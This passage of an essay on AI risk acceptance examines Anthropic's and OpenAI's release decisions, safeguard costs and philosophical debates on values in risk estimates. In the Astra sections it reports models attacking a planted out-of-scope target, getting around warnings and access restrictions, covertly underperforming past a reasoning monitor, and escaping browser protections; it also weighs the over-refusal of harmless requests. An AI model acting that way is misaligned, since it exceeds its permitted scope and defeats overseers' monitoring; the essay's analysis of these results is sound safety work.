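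A developer can also be wrong about whether its safeguards are switched on. The Next Web reports that, over eleven months, Anthropic ran 133 million exchanges with contractors without its bioweapon filters. If the safeguard in the invented example were off for eleven months of the year, the chance of hazard B would be about 1 in 10,800, barely lower than with no safeguard. Anthropic's gap affected only contractors, who are presumably much less dangerous than the general public, so the increase in risk was probably far smaller. Even so, an estimate of residual risk should include some chance that a safeguard is not working. Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing the gap, which outsiders could hardly have discovered.

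### A model that Anthropic did not release

In the August report, Anthropic also disclosed an internal model called Model 2. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying it has no current plans to release the model externally. Anthropic was less confident in its assessment of Model 2 than in its assessments in earlier reports, because its most concrete task-based tests no longer registered increases in capability.

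It is hard to infer Anthropic's release rule from its decision to hold back Model 2, although withholding a capable model ought to reveal more about a company's rule than another release does. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi suggests several plausible reasons for the decision. Anthropic might have specialised the model for internal tasks, considered it too dangerous, or worried that releasing it would help other developers move faster. Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of substituting for Anthropic's own researchers, compared with 54.8% for Mythos Preview, but this result is consistent with any of these explanations.

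Keeping a model inside the company protects the public from users who would misuse it. It does much less to prevent sabotage, because the threat in Anthropic's reports comes from models that organisations such as AI developers use heavily. If Anthropic held Model 2 back for safety reasons, it would still need a separate argument for using the model internally.

### OpenAI's release of Astra

OpenAI treated an unclear result as a reason for precaution when it assessed GPT-6 Astra. On August 7, 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out the Critical level and was pausing any internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security controls. On September 1, it concluded that Astra had reached that level and released the model two days later.

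OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes how the company decided whether its safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk of severe harm, which was the test for release. Staff wrote an internal Safeguards Report, which informed a recommendation from the Safety Advisory Group. OpenAI's leadership then determined that the safeguards were sufficient for a public launch. The card summarises the report but omits details that might help attackers. This process has some of the structure of a safety case, but the standard of "sufficient" is no more precise than "safe enough".

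OpenAI addressed severity through three misuse scenarios: a self-spreading attack on widely used software, disruption of critical infrastructure such as industrial control systems, and a break-in to international financial systems with consequences in the billions of dollars. It assessed whether Astra would reduce the expertise, time, cost or effort needed for each. This assessment helps show how much the model would help an attacker, but it does not give the probability that an attack would succeed.

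Many of the figures in OpenAI's documents compare Astra with its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In one set of tests, attackers used prompts designed to trick the model into helping with cyberattacks. Astra refused 91.5% of them, while OpenAI reports 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The improvement is large, but a refusal rate cannot be used as a probability of harm, because an attacker can try again. If every attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who tried ten times would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. This calculation does not estimate the actual danger, because real attempts are not independent and the released product has further filters that these tests left out.

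### What the safeguards cost

OpenAI was fairly open about the drawbacks of making Astra safer. It delayed parts of the model's development and release for several weeks. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges a "significant compute cost" for monitoring how Astra uses tools when customers run it. One measured part of the automated search for weaknesses took an estimated 200,000 hours on a standard graphics chip. The company also expected its safeguards to interrupt some legitimate work, including defensive security work.

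To limit that last cost, OpenAI restricted the strongest cyber features instead of withholding the whole model. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that only a small group of testers would get these features at first. The group includes the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure, according to Fortune (2026), and OpenAI planned to widen access through Daybreak Blue, a programme for defenders, once it was confident that Astra had "the right calibration". Outsiders cannot tell from this phrase what result would satisfy the company.

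The system card shows how much the restriction affects defenders. Security staff sometimes write a working attack to prove that a flaw is real. Astra completed 2.4% of such tasks with standard access and 92% under Daybreak Blue. For authorised simulated attacks on an organisation, the figures were 7.4% and 76.9%. These figures are an unusually exact measure of what a safeguard takes away from legitimate users. But OpenAI does not put a value on the lost work or compare it with the harm that the restriction averts, so the figures cover only one side of the comparison that ALARP or the cost-benefit rule would need.

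SecureBio, a non-profit, tested Astra's biological safeguards. The safeguarded version refused 82.9% of the requests it should refuse, compared with 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it allowed 95.3% of harmless requests, compared with 99% for Sol. If these rates applied to a million biology questions, 100 of them dangerous, the new safeguards would stop about 17 more dangerous requests and 37,000 more harmless ones. That is about 2,200 harmless requests refused for each additional dangerous one stopped. The real ratio should be lower, because ordinary questions are probably easier to recognise as harmless than those in the test. Even 2,200 refusals might be justified if the dangerous request could lead to a pandemic, but not if the asker could find the answer in a textbook.

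### Evidence for and against the release

OpenAI had good evidence that Astra was less likely to break rules than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, the company gave models extremely hard hacking tasks and planted a tempting target outside the assigned one. Astra never went after the planted target, while Sol did in about half of the runs (56% in OpenAI's September 1 announcement and 48% in its launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*).

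A behaviour can still occur even if its measured rate is zero. On September 9, six days after the release, OpenAI added a similar caution to the system card, saying that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability in other settings. Other tests found failures. When Astra met warnings or access restrictions in simulated office work, it tried to get around them in 19% of runs, down from 64% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI says these were mostly low-stakes situations without the safeguards that customers' versions have.

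Astra, however, is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. It controls its written reasoning better, which makes that reasoning a less reliable guide to what it is doing. When OpenAI told each model to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and hide that it was doing so on purpose, a monitor reading only the reasoning caught Astra less than 11% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol nearly always. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch Astra if the model tried to underperform covertly.

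So Astra seemed less inclined to misbehave but better able to conceal it. OpenAI gave more weight to the first finding. That is defensible, since Astra hid its underperformance only when OpenAI instructed it to, but confidence in a model's good behaviour depends partly on being able to notice bad behaviour. A developer needs a way to weigh a lower inclination to misbehave against a greater ability to conceal it, and the phrase "sufficiently minimize" doesn't specify one.

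Outside testers narrowed some of the uncertainty. AISI found that Astra had abilities that could help it evade monitoring. However, AISI had limited time, could not finish testing Astra as an agent, and made no claim about whether monitoring would work overall. Irregular, a security laboratory, saw Astra solve 86 of 226 difficult hacking challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but observed no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. But OpenAI's own experts saw Astra break out of a browser's protections after 29 hours, then adapt the attack to the official version, with all its defences, in another 12. A company relying on Irregular's results alone might have placed Astra below the Critical level and required weaker safeguards.

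### Why developers rely on judgement

Anthropic and OpenAI both say that test results alone are not enough to decide whether to release a model. Anthropic's most concrete tests stopped detecting improvements, as with Model 2. OpenAI treats its test results as a lower bound on what a model can do, because better prompting or longer runs might reveal more.

The cut-off scores in such tests, and the way answers are counted, also depend on judgement. For a new test of how well a model predicts the evolution of viruses that infect bacteria, OpenAI found it difficult to set a threshold and chose one using a simple baseline, internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. In an older biology test, Astra scored 63%, below the threshold of 80%, but OpenAI counted the model's refusals as correct answers, which raised the score to 90% and put it above the threshold. This was the cautious choice,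 because a model that refuses a question may still be able to answer it.

Another reason is that some failures appear only in use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long tasks that failed during limited internal use in ways that pre-deployment tests had missed. The company paused access, built new tests and monitoring based on those failures, and then restored limited access. It sees this as support for iterative deployment, or releasing a system in stages and learning from each one. This approach works much better for dangers like hazard A, and for small failures that resemble larger ones, than for hazard B.

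These are good reasons not to let a test score decide automatically, but a company can still state in advance what would make it stop. OpenAI already does so for security alerts. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), staff judge each alert and must halt the flagged process if they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. A comparable rule for releases might keep access restricted if an outside reviewer finds the safety argument inadequate, as METR did when it reviewed Anthropic's February report.

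Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, promises in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that the company will slow or stop when going ahead would pose an "unacceptable safety risk". For now, OpenAI decides which risks are unacceptable, and Lehane acknowledges that frontier laboratories largely set their own rules for such risks. He wants Congress to replace this arrangement with mandatory requirements, independent assessment and shared standards for when development should slow or stop.

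### Several rules can explain the same decision

Astra's release fits a capability rule best, because OpenAI strengthened its safeguards in response to the model reaching the Critical level, without waiting for an estimate of how likely an attack was. The rule does not explain why OpenAI considered those safeguards good enough for release, and other rules could have produced the same outcome.

Suppose one feature of the model in the invented example brings $80 million of the benefit but creates nine-tenths of hazard B. Withholding it costs $80 million and averts $90 million of expected harm, so under the cost-benefit rule the developer would release the model without the feature. ALARP also requires the restriction, because its cost is less than the harm averted and so is not grossly disproportionate. A capability rule might require it because the feature is dangerous. Someone who saw only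 the restricted release could not tell which of the three rules the developer had followed. The extended UK limit would still forbid the release, as it did with the $300 million safeguard.

The rules give different answers when a safeguard costs more than it saves. If the feature were worth $200 million, a developer applying the cost-benefit rule would keep it, while one applying ALARP with a disproportion factor of 10 would withhold it. To show which rule it follows, a developer would have to describe a safeguard it considered and rejected, and explain why. Astra's system card contains at least one possible example. For some requests from customers' own software, the monitor can raise an alert but cannot automatically stop the model, because the requests have no lasting identifier that links them. OpenAI explains this technical limitation, but an inspector applying ALARP would also ask what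 it would cost to require an identifier, and why Astra should be available through that route without one.

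## Can value judgements be kept out of the criteria?

When OpenAI's leaders decided that Astra's safeguards were sufficient, they also decided how much risk other people should bear. Most people would accept that this choice involves values, and that a regulator makes a similar choice when it sets a limit on risk.

A much more controversial claim is that values also affect the estimate that the regulator compares with the limit. If this is true, scientists who conclude that a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe have made moral judgements in reaching that figure. A society then cannot simply leave the estimate to experts and the limit to somebody more accountable. A developer whose own staff produce the estimate would influence how much risk people bear, even if a regulator wrote the acceptance criterion.

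Philosophers call the opposing view the value-free ideal. In *Inductive risk*, Dressel describes it as a duty to avoid significant non-epistemic value judgements as far as possible when making genuinely scientific choices. Non-epistemic values are moral, political or economic. Both sides agree that scientists need epistemic values, such as reliability, which concern how good something is as knowledge.

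### How sure is sure enough?

The best-known argument against the ideal comes from Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*. He thought that most earlier arguments were weak. It is true that scientists choose which problems to study and that they have human biases, but a defender of the ideal can answer that the choice of problem comes before the science starts, and that good scientists try to keep their biases out of it. Rudner's own argument concerns a step that scientists cannot leave out:

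1. Scientists, as part of their work, accept and reject hypotheses.
2. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis.
3. A scientist who accepts a hypothesis must therefore decide that the evidence for it is strong enough.
4. How strong is enough depends on how bad, morally, a mistake would be.
5. Scientists therefore make value judgements as part of their work.

Rudner noted that people would want to be very sure that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of poison, but would accept much weaker evidence that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. He also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project scientists needed to be that the first atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction before they set it off. Similarly, a tester needs much better evidence to conclude that an AI model cannot help anyone build a biological weapon than to conclude that it writes duller poems than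 its predecessor.

The philosopher Carl Hempel later named the problem "inductive risk", the chance of being wrong when one accepts or rejects a hypothesis.

### From the cost of mistakes to a threshold

Decision theory can make Rudner's fourth step exact. Jeffrey's *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956) describes a would-be skater who thinks the ice on a lake is four times as likely to hold as to break. If an afternoon's skating is as good as a soaking is bad, the skater should try the ice, because the expected gain is four times the expected loss.

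A developer can work out a release threshold in the same way. Suppose the system is either safe or dangerous, and a dangerous system would certainly cause a catastrophe if released. C is the loss from withholding a safe system, and L is the loss from releasing a dangerous one.

| | The system is safe | The system is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Release | No loss | L |
| Withhold | C | No loss |

If p is the probability that the system is dangerous, releasing it has an expected loss of p × L, and withholding it has an expected loss of (1 − p) × C. The developer should release the system if

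p × L < (1 − p) × C

which rearranges to

p < C ÷ (C + L)

For the skater, C and L are equal, so the threshold is one half. The ice has a 1 in 5 chance of breaking, which is below the threshold, so the risk is acceptable.

In the invented example, C is the $2 billion benefit and L is the $1 trillion loss from hazard B. Ignoring hazard A, the threshold is 2 ÷ 1,002, which is about 0.2%, or 1 in 501. At that threshold, withholding up to 500 safe systems is worthwhile if it stops one dangerous one. Hazard B's chance of 1 in 10,000 is well below the threshold, so the developer may release the model, as under the cost-benefit rule.

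If each death counts as $20 million instead of $10 million, L doubles and the threshold falls to about 0.1%. A developer who thinks there is a 0.15% chance that its system is dangerous should release it at the lower value and withhold it at the higher one, given the same evidence. Whether the evidence of safety is strong enough therefore depends on the dollar value assigned to a death, as Rudner's argument implies.

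### Reporting the probability and stopping there

Jeffrey agreed that accepting a hypothesis would require a value judgement, but concluded that scientists should not accept hypotheses at all. Suppose tests make it very probable that a batch of polio vaccine contains no active virus. A doctor is deciding whether to give it to children, and a vet is deciding whether to give it to pet monkeys. The evidence might be good enough for the monkeys but not for the children, so a scientist who declares the batch safe or unsafe will mislead one of them. Always using the strictest standard would deprive the vet of a vaccine that is good enough for monkeys. If the scientist reports a probability instead, the doctor and the vet can each compare it with their own threshold.

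This fits AI well because a developer can release the same model in several ways. Suppose a dangerous model would cause $1 trillion of damage if anyone could download its weights, but only $100 billion if the developer hosted it and could switch it off. If the benefit is $2 billion either way, the threshold probability of danger is 1 in 501 for publishing the weights and 1 in 51 for hosting. An assessor's estimate of 1 in 200 would then give the developer a reason to host the model and keep the weights private. If the assessor reported only that the model was "safe", the developer could not tell which kind of release the evidence supported.

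Rudner had anticipated this proposal. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 1 in 200 is accepting the hypothesis that the probability is 1 in 200, and must have decided that the evidence for it was good enough. Jeffrey replied that scientists should not accept hypotheses about probabilities either, though he counted Rudner's objection among the most serious difficulties for his view. He also admitted that his proposal needs a satisfactory theory of probability, would be hard to carry out, and does not resemble ordinary science, since physics books state Maxwell's equations as laws without saying how probable they are.

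Rudner's answer seems too quick. Someone who is 90% confident that it will rain can say so without establishing that their confidence is exactly 90%. But a careful estimate takes work, and the assessor has to decide when to stop. An assessor who, after a week, estimates the probability of harm at 1 in 200 could spend another month looking for overlooked ways the model might cause harm. Whether the extra month is worthwhile depends on how much damage a wrong estimate could do. The stakes can therefore affect the estimate, even if the assessor never calls the model safe.

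In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele thinks Rudner's critics had a point but defends his conclusion for scientists who advise policymakers. Her argument is partly about the form in which advisers have to report their results. This matters for AI because companies often report risk in a few words. If the only options are "very low", "low" and "moderate", an assessor whose belief falls between two of them has to pick one, and will naturally consider which mistake would be worse. Anthropic faced such a choice when it raised its rating of misalignment risk.

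### Choices that never reach the decision-maker

*Science Wars and Policy Wars* (Douglas, 2009) says that science always leaves a gap between the evidence and the theory that scientists infer from it. Rudner and Jeffrey focused on the end of the process, when a scientist accepts a hypothesis or reports a probability. In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, Douglas (2000) argues that scientists can make consequential mistakes earlier, when they choose a method, classify the evidence or interpret it. She thinks they have to take into account any harm they can foresee from such mistakes.

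Most of her examples come from research on dioxins, a group of toxic pollutants. In a study published in 1978, Richard Kociba and other toxicologists at Dow Chemical gave rats dioxin for two years and then examined their livers for tumours. Regulators relied heavily on the results. Another pathologist re-examined the slides of the female rats' livers in 1980 for the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), and a group of seven did so in 1990 at the request of the paper industry. They counted different numbers of tumours. The seven pathologists had to vote on how to classify what they saw, and they called it a consensus when at least four agreed.

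A pathologist who classifies every borderline growth as harmless may make dioxin look safer than it is, and regulators may then allow too much of it. Classifying them all as cancerous may impose needless costs on industry. Douglas argues that pathologists have to consider which outcome would be worse. Hiding which rats had received dioxin would normally help, because any tendency to over-count or under-count would then affect treated and untreated rats alike. In this study, though, the higher doses had visibly poisoned the liver, so the pathologists could recognise those slides, which also had the most borderline growths.

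The study also left open whether there is a dose below which dioxin does not cause cancer. Tumours did not increase significantly at the lowest dose, but groups of only 50 female rats were too small to detect an increase of one percentage point. Scientists could reasonably assume either that a safe dose exists or that it doesn't. Countries that assumed a safe dose exists allowed about 100 times as much dioxin in the environment as countries that did not.

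AI tests can likewise miss a problem when the sample is small. If a model misbehaves in 1% of runs, a test of 50 runs has about a 60% chance of finding nothing. Testers also have to decide how to classify results. OpenAI chose which mistake to guard against when it counted Astra's refusals as correct answers in a biology test.

The effect of such choices is easiest to see with a pass mark. Suppose 1 in 500 models is dangerous, and a developer withholds every model that its test flags. A stricter pass mark catches more dangerous models but also flags more safe ones. With C still at $2 billion, the average losses per model are as follows.

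| Pass mark | Safe models flagged | Dangerous models missed | Loss at $10 million per death | Loss at $20 million per death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 20% | 5% | $500 million | $600 million |
| Lenient | 5% | 20% | $500 million | $900 million |

The two pass marks are about equally good if a death is valued at $10 million, but the strict one is clearly better at $20 million. An evaluator who chooses the lenient mark, perhaps because other laboratories use it, is therefore treating a death as worth no more than about $10 million. The developer's leaders may never learn of this valuation, because they see only that the model passed.

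This is the core of Douglas's reply to Jeffrey and to the philosopher Ernan McMullin, who also wanted to leave such considerations to the people who apply the science. Decision-makers cannot weigh a risk that nobody has told them about. For example, a regulator who receives a count of tumours does not learn how many were borderline. Douglas adds that people treat scientists' statements as authoritative, so scientists can foresee that a mistaken one may do damage. She argues that exempting them from thinking about that damage would amount to saying they are not morally responsible for what they do as scientists.

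She accepts that her argument has limits. Scientists who are practically certain of something need not consider what would happen if they were wrong, and mistakes in some fields have no foreseeable consequences outside those fields. She also does not defend wishful thinking. A developer can reasonably demand stronger evidence of safety because a catastrophe would be terrible, but the money it would lose by withholding the model is not evidence that the model is safe.

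### Careful wording as a way out

The pathologists could have avoided some of these judgements by reporting borderline growths as borderline. Betz (2013), in *In defence of the value free ideal*, argues that scientists in general can avoid value-laden decisions in this way, by making their uncertainties explicit and wording their findings carefully. His example is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments. Unlike Jeffrey, he does not require scientists to give probabilities. They can give a range, or say that something is possible. A claim that is cautious enough will be practically certain, and Douglas agrees that scientists need not consider the consequences of error when making practically certain claims.

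OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. People with very different values could have agreed with that statement, but OpenAI made a value judgement when it treated its uncertainty as a reason to pause some of its work.

But a cautious claim can be too weak to act on. An assessor might be practically certain that the chance of a catastrophe is between 1 in 10 million and 1 in 50. The threshold of 1 in 501 is inside that range, so the developer will want a narrower range, which is more likely to be wrong. The assessor then has to decide how much risk of error to accept, which is the decision Betz wanted to avoid. *The example of the IPCC does not vindicate the Value Free Ideal*, a reply to Betz, argues that even the IPCC has to "translate" claims. A report that ministers can use has to leave out some uncertainties, and its writers must judge which ones matter.

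This does not refute the ideal as Dressel words it, since scientists could still avoid value judgements as far as possible. Betz's advice is good even if a few such judgements remain, because a report that states its uncertainties lets outsiders remake the decision with different values. Most specialists now reject the value-free ideal, according to Brown, although the question is not completely settled.

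*Technocratic legitimacy and the value-free ideal* (2023) raises a more political objection. In almost any dispute, someone can make a reasonable technical case for a different method or more data, and an interested party with money can usually find a qualified expert to make it. A developer could keep asking for another study before accepting that a model is dangerous, and a campaigner could do the same before accepting that it is safe. A rule about who bears the burden of proof would end the argument, but whoever writes it has to decide whether it would be worse to release a dangerous model or to withhold a safe one.

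Rudner still thought science should aim for objectivity. He thought scientists should be precise about the value judgements they make, since a scientist who makes them unconsciously or haphazardly has no control over part of the method. Carrier (2021) suggests in *What Does Good Science-Based Advice to Politics Look Like?* that advisers state social values as separate premises, without endorsing them, and work out several policy packages that serve different goals. For the invented example, an assessor could publish a table like the one below and let somebody else choose the row. The table assumes that the developer cannot buy the safeguard, and it ignores hazard A.

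| Value of averting one death | Highest acceptable chance of hazard B | Verdict at 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 1 in 501 | Release |
| $20 million | 1 in 1,001 | Release |
| $100 million | 1 in 5,001 | Release |
| $300 million | 1 in 15,001 | Withhold |

People who place different values on averting a death, anywhere from $10 million to $100 million, could agree on this release without settling that difference. If the estimated chance of harm were 1 in 1,000, they would have to settle it before they could agree.

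### Separating assessors from deciders

Governments have tried to keep politics out of risk estimates by dividing the work. The EPA's assessment of formaldehyde shows why they might want to. Agency staff assessed the hazard in 1980 and early 1981. Mayo (1988) recounts that after the Reagan administration took office, the agency's new head did not sign the resulting recommendation, and new staff revised the assessment. They removed the highest risk estimates, gave less weight to studies that had found harm in rats, and gave more weight to human studies that had not found harm.

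In 1983, the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, recommended a clear distinction between assessing risks and deciding what to do about them. *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* describes a process in which assessors identify the hazard, work out how the harm depends on the dose, estimate how many people are exposed and describe the resulting risk. Risk managers then consider costs, politics and the available options. The council did not want to put the two groups in separate organisations. It also recognised that assessors have to choose assumptions where the science is incomplete, and it recommended guidelines to make these choices consistent.

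*Technocratic legitimacy and the value-free ideal* calls the resulting appearance of value-freedom a "façade", which scientists and policymakers maintain by pretending that only risk managers have to think about consequences. Douglas had similarly argued in her dissertation, *The Use of Science in Policy-Making*, that nobody can claim risk assessment is value-free and that the process has to change to reflect this. The formaldehyde case can support either side. A firmer separation might have protected the original assessment, but the new staff could rewrite it only because the evidence left so much room for judgement.

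The council changed its approach in a 1996 report, *Understanding Risk*, which recommended that agencies alternate between analysis and deliberation and involve the people affected from the beginning. Those people would help decide which harms the analysts should study and how to deal with uncertainty. This takes longer, and well-organised groups may dominate the discussion, but it gives the public some influence over the choices that Douglas describes.

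OpenAI's process for Astra resembled the 1983 model, since staff wrote a report on the safeguards and the company's leaders then decided. But both groups work for the company that sells Astra, so separating the two roles protects the estimate less than it would in a public agency. The 1983 guidelines on assumptions may be more useful for AI. A regulator could require all developers to count refusals as correct answers when they test for dangerous knowledge, and to treat a test as inconclusive if it is too small to detect a 1% failure rate. These rules would also contain value judgements, but every developer would have to follow the same ones, and the public could examine them before any results came in.

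### The judgements behind a limit on AI risk

Koessler and colleagues identify three trade-offs that anyone who sets an acceptable level of AI risk has to make.

Developers have to weigh potential harms against benefits, which the formula does by comparing L with C, but somebody first has to decide which harms and benefits count. Koessler and colleagues suggest, as an example, a limit that covers harm to users and harm by criminals who use the model but leaves out workers who lose their jobs to AI. Leaving them out makes the limit easier to apply, but it also means that a release could satisfy the limit and still put a million people out of work.

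Whoever sets the criteria also has to decide how much the cost of safeguards should matter. Under ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"), cost has no effect on the upper limit on risk. A regulator that sets a higher limit because safeguards are expensive is making the public accept more risk so that the developer can spend less.

The last trade-off is between false alarms, which hold back systems that are safe enough, and misses, which let through systems that are not. In the invented example, the threshold formula already gives a miss 500 times the weight of a false alarm. If the regulator adds a tenfold safety margin, the developer may release the model only if the chance of danger is below about 1 in 5,000. The margin is justified if it corrects for estimates that are probably too optimistic. If the regulator adds it only because catastrophes are terrible, it counts their severity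 twice, since the formula already includes it.

The trade-off is harder still when nobody can justify any probability. For such cases, the statistician Abraham Wald proposed the minimax rule, which is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. If the worst outcome of withholding a model is a loss of $2 billion and the worst outcome of releasing it is a loss of $1 trillion, the developer should withhold it. The rule would therefore forbid almost any release that could conceivably lead to a catastrophe. Jeffrey called it a "counsel of extreme conservatism or pessimism" but thought it might sometimes be right, and regretted that nobody had explained when. A less extreme method is Robust Decision Making, which Ziosi and colleagues describe as common in planning for climate change and disasters. Analysts test each option against many plausible futures and several measures of success.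 They don't need a single probability, but they still have to decide which futures are plausible and what counts as success.

The formula also assumes that a loss from releasing a model is morally equivalent to an equal loss from withholding one. Many people think it is worse to kill someone than to fail to save someone, and they would want a stricter threshold. Koessler and colleagues point out that every type of acceptance criterion reflects an ethical viewpoint, which people rarely make explicit. A limit on risk mostly reflects concern for overall welfare, but a regulator can adjust it for fairness. American oil and gas facilities, for example, must meet stricter limits on risk to people in schools, hospitals and prisons. An AI regulator could similarly set a stricter limit for harm to children, whatever the effect on overall welfare.

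The EU AI Act requires the remaining risk of a high-risk system to be acceptable, but leaves most of these questions unanswered. In *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI Act* (2024), Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt argue that the Act conflates trustworthiness with the acceptability of risk. They reviewed research on trust in public institutions and their use of AI, and concluded that the EU's idea of trust is too simple. People's trust in a system may not match how trustworthy it is, and finding its risks acceptable does not guarantee that people will trust it. Distrust seems particularly likely when the provider makes that finding. A job applicant wrongly rejected by an automated system will probably want to know who judged that risk acceptable, and on whose behalf.

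### Who should decide?

Norwegian rules let offshore oil companies set their own risk acceptance criteria. Abrahamsen and Aven (2012) concluded in *Why risk acceptance criteria need to be defined by the authorities and not the industry?* that this would not generally serve society, because a company that ignores losses to others will choose a criterion that is too lax.

The threshold formula shows how much a developer's threshold can differ from society's. Suppose the developer in the invented example would keep $1 billion of the benefit and could lose at most $50 billion before going bankrupt. Considering only its own interests, it should release the model if the chance of danger is below 1 in 51, or about 2%. Society's threshold is 1 in 501, almost ten times stricter. A developer that estimated the risk honestly and calculated correctly would still, by its own threshold, release models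 that the public should want it to withhold.

The people at risk have some influence over regulators, through elections and courts. Ziosi and colleagues note that in American aviation, the Federal Aviation Administration, not manufacturers, sets the maximum acceptable rate of catastrophic accidents. Few passengers would want each manufacturer to choose its own rate.

But regulators have biases too. People blame them for disasters they allowed, but seldom for medical advances they prevented. The British taskforce on nuclear regulation found excessive caution of this kind. A national regulator may also ignore people in other countries, who could benefit from a model or die because of it. These biases are reasons to make regulators publish their reasoning and count benefits, but they don't show that companies would make better decisions.

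Developers can correctly reply that they understand their models much better than any regulator does, and that the technology changes faster than public bodies can write rules. Both points are important, but they mostly concern estimating the risk, not deciding how much of it to accept. Knowing how a model works does not give anyone special insight into how many deaths are worth a medical advance. The speed of change also matters less for setting the limit, because a regulator does not have to choose a new acceptable chance of 100,000 deaths each time a company improves its model.

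Developers lack some of the expertise needed even to estimate the risk. Koessler and colleagues point out that companies know what their models can do and how customers use them, while governments have intelligence about likely attackers and society's weak points. Each would need the other's knowledge to estimate the risk of a biological attack well.

The developers' argument is strongest against rules that prescribe particular tests or safeguards, because these may be out of date within a year. A fixed limit avoids that problem. But if Douglas is right, the company's staff will still make value judgements when they choose pass marks and classify results. A regulator that sets only the limit would leave those judgements to the company. Koessler and colleagues think regulators may need to make their own risk estimates to check the companies' figures, which would take a lot of effort and expertise.

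Regulators also need a way to find out how much risk the public would accept. Some have looked at the risks people already take, such as driving, but drivers choose to drive and get the benefit themselves. Hardly anyone has agreed to bear the risk from an AI model they don't use. Others have compared an industry's risks with those of another industry that provides similar benefits, as American nuclear regulators did with coal power. This is difficult for AI because there may be no other industry with comparable benefits.

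A survey could ask people directly what chance of catastrophe they would accept, but 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 10 million may sound much the same to someone who has never compared such chances. An easier question, based on the threshold formula, is how many useful, safe models they would give up to prevent one catastrophe that kills 100,000 people. Someone who answers 5,000 is choosing a threshold of 1 in 5,001. The answers would still depend on how well people understood what the models could do for them and whether they believed the catastrophe was possible.

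Panels may work better than surveys because their members can hear evidence and question experts before they answer. Ziosi and colleagues mention proposals to set AI risk thresholds with public input, including through panels of different stakeholders. Such a panel could also examine some of the choices behind the estimate, such as whether a lenient pass mark was reasonable, but it would need access to test results and internal reports that companies now mostly keep to themselves.
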